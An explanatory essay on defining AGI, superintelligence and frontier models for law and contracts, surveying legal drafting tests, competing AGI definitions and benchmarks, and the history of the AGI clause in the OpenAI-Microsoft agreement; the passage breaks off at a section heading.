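# Defining AGI, Superintelligence and "Advanced AI" for Policy, and How Company Safety Levels Relate to Them

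## What must a definition do when it is written into a policy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, means a system that far exceeds human ability across most domains. Researchers dispute the exact test for both. "Advanced AI" is a looser term that policymakers use for the most capable systems of the day, while a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model among the most capable available. AGI and superintelligence began as terms for researchers and essayists, but they now appear in contracts and bills, where money or legal duties can depend on whether a system fits the term.

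The AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their own terms in their published safety frameworks, which link what a model can do to the precautions the company promises to take. The levels in these frameworks measure something different from AGI, although people often confuse the two in public debate.

A rule about frontier models cannot work unless people can tell which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when the term is vague, some firms comply with duties they do not owe, others miss duties they do owe and face penalties, and the public gets less protection and more litigation.

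### What a definition can point at

An AI model is the trained core of a product, a very large set of numbers (its "weights") that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. An AI system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as the chat window, the search tool and other programs it can call. Laws often regulate the system, but it is hard to tell what a system includes. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Wayne Law Review*, the legal scholar Paul Weitzel gives the example of an app that hires outdoor workers and uses a weather service to estimate how many it needs. European law treats such an app as high-risk, but no law or policy that Weitzel reviewed defines "system", so it is unclear whether the weather service must also meet the requirements for high-risk products. A definition that covers models instead of systems avoids this problem.

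Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write the total as a power of ten. Models have tended to become more capable as developers train them with more compute. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the hardware.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. It may be a benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions or tasks, or a trial of a specific skill, such as finding flaws in software. Evaluators generally cannot run one until the model exists.

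Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model, such as filters on dangerous requests or tight security around the weights. A definition has to specify whether a model is assessed with or without its safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, no longer in force, covered models with the listed dangerous abilities even if the developer supplied them with technical protections. If the order had exempted models with safeguards, a developer could have avoided regulation by adding a filter, even though users sometimes defeat filters.

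A threshold is a stated line that triggers a duty, restriction or review when it is crossed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that advised the state, describes it as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value. Other fields of law also rely on such rules. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. The report acknowledges that thresholds are an imperfect fit for most risks, because those risks rise gradually and a threshold takes effect at a single point.

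### Four jobs

A definition in a policy can serve at least four purposes: setting the scope of a law, triggering a duty, specifying what the law forbids, and naming a goal. Wording that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

The European Union's AI Act uses definitions in three of these roles. Its definition of "AI system" sets the law's outer scope. Narrower terms trigger duties. For example, the developer of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Other wording defines prohibited practices, such as scraping faces from security-camera footage to build a facial recognition database. The remaining role, naming a goal, is found mostly in company charters, national strategies and international declarations. Many of these documents name a goal without defining it, which usually does little harm because nobody is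 required to meet it.

Prohibitions need the most precise language. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The Court of Justice of the European Union likewise requires that rules let people know precisely what their obligations are. The American principle also applies to laws that require an act, so a duty has the same problem if it is unclear when it applies.

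OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This works as a goal, because staff and investors can tell from it roughly what the company hopes to build. But it could fail as a legal trigger, for example in a statute that required the developer to call in inspectors on the day its system met the description. Weitzel argues that, read literally, the world reached AGI in the Victorian era, because by 1901 machines had taken over most of the work that people did for a living in 1700. The steel plough alone cut the time needed to till a field from 96 hours to eight.

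Weitzel anticipates two replies. The first is that a plough is not autonomous, and on that point the Charter's wording seems to me safe enough. The second is that it took many different machines to displace all that labour. His answer to this one is a stronger challenge to the Charter's definition. If one system has to do most of the work by itself, an economy in which software did 49 per cent of all labour and robots did another 49 per cent would still not contain AGI. If a statute used this definition, an inspector would need to know whether several systems count together, which year's economy supplies the list of work, and who does the measuring. The Charter had no reason to settle these questions.

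### The tests of a good legal definition

Before AGI appeared in legislation, Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) drew six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. Over-inclusive definitions violate proportionality, the principle that rules should go no further than their purpose requires, and under-inclusive ones make the law ineffective. Definitions must also be precise and understandable to satisfy the principle of legal certainty in Europe and the vagueness doctrine in the United States. Finally, they should be practicable and adaptable (Schuett calls the latter flexibility) as a matter of good legislative practice.

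He then tested existing definitions of "AI" against the requirements, along with definitions that instead name a technique (such as reinforcement learning), an application (such as facial recognition) or a capability (such as physically handling objects).

| Requirement | What it asks | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that need no regulation | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
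| Not under-inclusive | Take in the cases that do need it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Give a clear yes or no in a particular case | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Understandable | Let a non-expert apply it, at least in principle | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Practicable | Allow a decision with little effort, on information people usually have | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
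| Adaptable | Survive technical progress | Passes | Unknown | Debatable | Passes |

Schuett admits that these verdicts are subjective. Some of the passes look generous, particularly the one for the precision of capabilities. His example, whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, has a yes-or-no answer, but how much a chatbot helps someone trying to make a weapon is a matter of degree. The failures are easier to accept, since a definition based on handling objects would cover both an industrial robot and a vending machine, and only the robot is likely to need a safety regime. Schuett proposes combining elements, so that a law might cover facial recognition (an application) for police use when it relies on supervised learning (a technique).

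Schuett considers "AI" an extremely vague term, so he rejects the objection that courts could cope with it as they do with the vague words found in all law. He adds that leaving the definition to judges would not avoid the problem, because they would have to develop a test that meets the same requirements. He allows that whether judges might do it better depends partly on legal tradition, since lawyers from common-law countries are more comfortable with definitions that courts build case by case.

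Practicability depends partly on when a developer can find out that a rule applies, which matters especially for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this determination time. A developer can know the amount of compute before training, but evaluation results only afterwards and the number of users only once the product is on the market. A law can hardly require careful handling of training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applied. The report also discusses whether outsiders can check if a developer is covered. It cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance".

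Arnold, Bullock and colleagues extend Schuett's list to include resistance to circumvention in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, a response to an early version of the California report. This addition is sensible because developers can design around a line once they know where it is.

The tests also conflict with each other. A numerical threshold is about as precise as a definition can get, but it tends to become outdated. American export controls in the 1990s defined a "supercomputer" by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the measure itself eventually became obsolete, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts.

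### One hundred definitions

A study by Weitzel offers evidence on how well real policies meet these tests. He collected one hundred AI policies from sixty-two countries and international bodies, using news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches. He looked for documents specifically about AI that governments had enacted or adopted. He then coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped the words by theme, putting "learning" and "adapting" together, for example.

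Thirty-two of the hundred policies had no definition. They included some binding laws as well as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which came out of the first international AI safety summit. The most common element in the definitions was autonomy or decision-making, which appeared in 54, followed by the word "system" in 48 and learning or adapting in 46. Thirty-six compared the machine with humans in some way.

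A quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use definitions that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI. The definitions are this broad because they rely on words that sound restrictive but exclude almost nothing. Many require that a system "infer" its outputs from its inputs. Weitzel argues that a mercury thermometer does that, and so does a sundial, which turns the angle of the sun into the hour. Others require that the output influence a physical or virtual environment, but any working machine would meet that requirement.

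Other definitions are too narrow. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives", and several governments copied the phrase. Read literally, it would exclude a system from the law once the system began to pursue its own objectives, which is when regulators would most want the law to apply.

Weitzel does not present the survey as a census. One person did the coding, and the sample is looser than the method suggests, since the appendix includes Canada's Bill C-27, which it lists as tabled rather than enacted. The calculator result also depends on reading each definition without charity. The recitals, the explanatory text of the EU's Act, exclude systems that only carry out calculations a person could do by hand and fully understand. Weitzel answers that all computation breaks down into simple steps of that kind, as Alan Turing showed.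 That is theoretically correct, but a judge can tell a calculator from a chatbot without a theory of computation. The main problem is probably with products in between, such as Microsoft Word, which meets the EU definition on Weitzel's reading.

A very broad definition may do little damage if other terms limit the policy's scope. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) assume that no single definition of AI is correct, and find that companion terms such as "developer", "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" often determine who is covered and when. Schuett had earlier called the definition in the draft EU Act an "empty shell", with the substance in the annexes. The handbook also advises lawmakers to consider leaving AI undefined when they are mainly targeting existing harms, such as discrimination or unsafe products.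 This is harder to do when they are worried about how capable the technology itself might become.

When a definition can't be perfect, its drafter can still choose whether it covers too much or too little. Weitzel would prefer an overly broad definition in a law on autonomous weapons, because the main danger is that developers will design systems to avoid it. For a telemarketing law, Weitzel would accept an overly narrow definition, because a few extra sales calls matter less than compliance costs for every maker of a mobile app.

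### Three families

The definitions that matter for the most powerful AI belong to three families: general ability, proxies, and capability thresholds in one risk domain.

Definitions by general ability, such as those of AGI and superintelligence, compare a system with people across a wide range of tasks. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) says that anyone who defines AI for law faces a choice between technical and human-based vocabulary, and these definitions use the human-based kind. Comparison with humans can mislead in both directions. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with a script of a page and a half, persuaded many users that it was intelligent, while a machine with great powers unlike ours might score poorly. Weitzel accepts, however, that human ability works better as a minimum ("at least as capable as") than as a standard of likeness, because a definition that sets a minimum still covers superhuman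 systems.

Schuett doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for law. He proposed that a law on AGI should instead cover systems with abilities that might lead to it, such as "recursive self-improvement", which he defined as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. This definition is also too imprecise, because a chess program that gets better by playing against itself would seem to qualify.

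Proxies are easily measured quantities, such as training compute or company revenue, that stand in for a danger that is hard to measure. They do well on precision and practicability. But compute tracks risk only indirectly, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) therefore treats compute as an initial filter, after which the developer must carry out a proper risk assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees that compute should not be the only measure, and is even more sceptical of measures of company size. A headcount rule could miss a firm like DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly influential model, and cover a large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

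Capability thresholds in one risk domain specify a dangerous thing that a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They are similar to the US limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory checks by testing the product itself. Most of the companies' safety levels are based on thresholds of this kind. They measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do and don't require a theory of general intelligence. But they depend on tests that people trust, and regulators, developers and outside evaluators have yet to agree on which ones to trust.

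## What do people mean by artificial general intelligence?

The term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes this as an early definition. The definition sets requirements for both how a system is built and what it can be used for. Only the requirement about use would matter to anyone writing a rule, because a system simpler than a brain could still do all the thinking in a factory or an army headquarters. Gubrud did not specify how well the system has to do the job.

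Shane Legg, later a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). The book describes AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were made, and it does not use human ability as a standard.

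### A formula without humans

Legg and Marcus Hutter went on to turn this idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and write it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that takes in what has happened so far and picks a next action. μ is an environment, such as a chess game or a maze, that returns observations and a reward after each action. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, capped at 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe, and the formula adds up the agent's results across all of them.

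The remaining term is a weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the weight halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter need some weighting because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in an average. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best one. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

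This measure captures the meaning of "general" very well. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low on it. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complicated environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards would score higher, because it would learn something in nearly every environment.

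The formula has no pass mark, though. The highest possible score is that of AIXI, an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting would also be odd for a regulator to use, because an agent's score would depend mainly on toy problems. A hospital or a stock market would take a very long program to describe, so it would count for next to nothing.

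### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses a more familiar test, comparing the system with people at economically valuable work. As Weitzel's example of the steel plough showed, this leaves much open. Aguilera Briones (2026) adds in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the Charter does not specify the quality of the work, its cost or how much supervision is allowed. Economic value also differs from intelligence, since a machine can displace a worker by being cheaper without matching the worker's mind, and can match people at things nobody is paid to do.

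Small changes in the wording of an economic definition can shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 as the date by which the full automation of labour was as likely as not. Those forecasts predate this year's models and may be much too late. The 69-year gap is still striking, because a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job.

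Other economic tests use a single number, such as 10 per cent growth in world GDP or, in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Under METR's own working definition, which has no monetary threshold, a system is AGI if it automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

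Some writers prefer other terms. "Transformative AI" refers to AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. This is even harder to use as a legal trigger than the Charter's definition of AGI, since historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "powerful AI", which he described in a 2024 essay as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work by itself for days or weeks. His description is close to METR's definition of AGI.

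### Learning something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that most tests of AI measure skill when they should measure intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills that its training did not prepare it for. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument: with enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled even if it cannot reason about anything unfamiliar. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, defines AGI in a similar way in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

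The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people and new to the machine. For years, language models scored poorly on them even as the models grew larger. GPT-4.5 scored about 10 per cent on the first version, where people score above 95 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry from 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent in the 2025 competition on the second version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

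ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March, places an AI system in a small, unfamiliar game without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out the people who didn't complete it makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and at its highest effort setting it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. GPT-6.2 has since reached 100 per cent, and models from Google and Anthropic have passed 97 per cent.

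Astra's near-perfect result depended on the software around the model, called a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with this harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports the higher score and says in a footnote that the adapter matches real-world performance better. That is a fair defence, but ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the plain harness too.

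ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. Before any model had solved the test, Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on it, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that an unsolved benchmark would show that AGI had not arrived, but a solved one would not show that it had. ARC-AGI-3 could therefore only rule AGI out, and it can no longer do that for a system like Astra with its adapter. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* drew a bolder conclusion from the same result, but its "competent AGI" is hardly general, because it only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision.

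### Levels and percentiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) classifies AI systems by generality and performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. It rates generality as either narrow or general, and measures performance mostly in percentiles of skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the levels: "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile on most tasks, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The "Emerging" level is below these and roughly matches an unskilled person. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI.

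On this scale, the chatbots of about 2024 were already "Emerging AGI", although Aguilera Briones notes that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the next level up, "Competent". A statute that used the framework would therefore have to name a level. If it said only "AGI", a developer and a regulator could cite the same paper and reach opposite conclusions about whether a system qualified.

In the grid, a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the choice between narrow and general is too crude, and propose five grades of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle varied tasks in several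 domains. Extra columns would describe real products better, but the more serious gap is that nobody has specified the tasks. Morris and colleagues explained what a good set of tests would need but did not supply one.

Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg and Morris, have started to fill this gap. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. People and AI systems would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions, and each system would get a percentile for each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would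 match at least half the people tested, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

The paper does not say which of these profiles would be AGI. Its examples are hypothetical, and it reports large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The comparison group has changed since 2023, from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In a field such as medicine, the new standard is much lower, because very few people in the sample would have any medical training.

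### Ten domains at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to defining AGI by a single number. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. They base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the map has sixteen broad abilities, and the team left out six physical or sensory ones. The resulting test has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

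| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned four of these points, two for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability, while GPT-5 earned all ten. Overall, GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, though their scores were the same in three domains. Of those 30 points, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and 10 came from seeing and hearing.

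Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weighting leads to some strange results for individual skills. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and keeping a beat and judging music are together worth as much as deduction.

The score for each domain is also capped. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, where the previous best bound was 240. Neither result would raise its mathematics score above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks. The cap is defensible in a definition of human-level AI, but it makes the total a poor guide to how powerful a system is.

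A system can also get a high total despite failing completely in one domain. With full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage, it would score 90 per cent, yet it would forget everything between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores other ways to combine the domain scores, using an exponent that controls how much a weakness counts. Taking the square root of each score before averaging, then squaring the result, lowers GPT-5's total from 57 per cent to 49 on the same test results. The geometric mean lowers it to zero, because it multiplies the scores together and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

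In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model's score would depend heavily on how the grader treated memory. OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of workarounds that hide a missing ability, and suggest that a real long-term memory might continually adjust the model's weights. But their sample questions check only behaviour, such as whether the system can recall a topic from yesterday's conversation, and a system with good notes could answer them. Whether the grader counts notes as memory could change the score by up to ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on manual grading and expect different people to arrive at different estimates, which is acceptable for research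 but awkward for a law that takes effect at 100 per cent.

### Where the definitions part

| Definition | Compared with | What would pass | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | The brain, and people doing the job | Usable in nearly any operation that needs human intelligence | Unclear |
| Legg and Hutter | Nobody | No pass mark | Not specified |
| OpenAI Charter | Human workers | Better at most economically valuable work | Included, read literally |
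| METR | Experts | Automates the vast majority of non-physical work | Excluded |
| ARC Prize | People learning a new skill | Learns any human skill as efficiently | Included in the definition, absent from the tests |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Skilled adults | 50th percentile on most tasks | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | 100 per cent across ten domains | Excluded |

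A definition of AGI can be harder to meet than its wording suggests, depending on which humans it uses for comparison. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled lawyers is better at law than nearly everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult" as their standard, but they explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which most graduates have not. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) includes a more demanding definition in its table, in which AGI has to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. Under many other definitions, such a system would already be superintelligent.

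Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure cognitive ability, not the quality of a system's sensors and limbs, which makes sense in psychology. But a government that used a purely cognitive definition for its employment policy would plan only for office work and overlook jobs such as nursing and building.

A system could also meet a definition based on ability years before it meets one based on economic effect, because employers may be slow to adopt it. Some forecasters therefore ask whether AI could feasibly automate more than 90 per cent of the roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Aguilera Briones replies that feasibility is hard to establish without deployment. But a law triggered by effects on jobs or growth would apply only after the change it was meant to manage.

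A similar question is what evaluators should test. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They accept the drawback that adding a tool can make a system count as more intelligent, which is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent show how much results can depend on this choice. If a statute set a threshold of 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, whether it covered Astra would depend on the harness.

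### One system, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones shows the practical effect of these differences using the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and the evidence comes from the systems of those years.

The claim that AI systems had reached AGI can succeed if AGI means better performance on a chosen set of tasks, provided the tasks seem broad enough. It fails under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which also refers to a well-educated adult but requires the full range of abilities, because the systems had almost no long-term memory. It also fails on Chollet's tests, where the best competition entry scored 24 per cent. The Levels of AGI framework rated the systems "Emerging". The claim could not be judged under the economic definitions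 without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

The result for Chollet's tests went out of date within months. This weakens the example but not the argument, since ARC Prize declined to declare AGI even after AI systems had beaten its test. Aguilera Briones considers a stronger objection, that the strict definitions demand too much, because a system's odd gaps may not matter if it can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones answers that this is a reason to prefer one definition over another, and that people should argue for that preference openly instead of treating it as a discovery about the machine.

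The paper also rates each type of definition as high, partial or low on five points, including whether it can become a test, whether it specifies the comparison group and whether its meaning stays stable over time. No definition rates high on all five. The Charter's definition rates partial on all five, while Chollet's and that of Hendrycks and colleagues each rate high on three. As with Weitzel's survey, one person did all the scoring. The high rating Chollet's definition gets for whether it can become a test also looks generous, since its own sponsors say that passing the test would not prove AGI.

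The exercise separately records who wrote each definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who can change the rule. OpenAI wrote the Charter and Google DeepMind wrote the Levels of AGI, and both companies build the systems being judged. That doesn't make the definitions wrong, but a government that copies one into law should at least ensure that the company can't later revise it or alone declare that the test has been met.

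### Whether to keep the term

Some researchers, including Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, think the field would be better off without AGI as a goal. The strongest version of the case, as Aguilera Briones describes it, is that more evidence will never settle the definition, because people who disagree about which abilities count as intelligence partly disagree about which abilities are worth having, and a benchmark can't resolve that. OpenAI's chief executive has also questioned whether the term is useful.

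A bad measure may also be worse than none. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares measuring intelligence badly to measuring happiness by how many times a day someone smiles. The essay relied on models' low scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark they have since nearly solved. Its warning still applies to single totals, such as GPT-5's 57 per cent, but applies less to a profile that shows each strength and weakness separately.

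For policy, a further problem with the term is that a government can have reason to worry about an AI system whether or not the system is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour the term, list other kinds of AI that matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI, such as systems that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or carry out AI research without people. In a recent example, expert testers found that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-defended web browsers.

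Those who want to keep the term and measure it reply that vagueness also causes problems. Burnell and colleagues argue that without a clear measure, people both underestimate and overhype current systems, and policymakers struggle to write good rules. Legg and Veness made a similar point in 2011, warning that researchers would have no reliable way to track progress on general intelligence until it had a precise definition. These are good reasons to measure general ability but weaker reasons to set a threshold for AGI, and Burnell and colleagues do not set one. Companies and legislators have nonetheless used the term in documents where someone may have to decide on a particular date whether a system qualifies.

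## What happened when AGI was written into a contract?

The best-known of these documents is the agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. The companies rewrote this provision several times, and OpenAI never invoked it.

| Version | Who could declare AGI | Test | What AGI would have cost Microsoft |
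|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's non-profit board | The Charter's definition | Its licence to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | Ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | Access to new technology, perhaps only after 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Not published | Exclusive rights, research methods and a share of revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

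### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its computing costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. This let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising it AGI, which OpenAI's Charter said should benefit all of humanity. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said in Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular technology.

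The announcement, which Brockman signed, described AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person could. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), its 36 pages instead define AGI in the Charter's words about economically valuable work. A system that ran warehouses, call centres and accounts departments better than people do might therefore satisfy the contract without being a world expert in any field.

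The Charter's wording leaves open which work counts and who measures it, so a dispute would have been hard to settle on the evidence. OpenAI responded by naming a decision-maker. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that the six members of the non-profit board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then not cover such a system.

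Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). If OpenAI had declared AGI, it could have kept its most valuable technology or sold it on new terms, leaving Microsoft with the older models. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw OpenAI's power to make one as possible leverage over the partnership.

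Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it, suspected the opposite bias. His *Complaint* (2024) alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He argued that the board would not admit this because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had picked its new members with Microsoft's approval, and because they knew too little about AI to judge independently.

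His evidence shows how hard the question would have been for a court. He cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier test. But few jobs consist of taking exams, so these results are weak evidence that GPT-4 could do most economically valuable work. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early "yet still incomplete" version of AGI, a qualification that supports the other side.

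No court ruled on the point. Musk's dispute with OpenAI went to a federal jury in 2026 on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

### A hundred billion dollars

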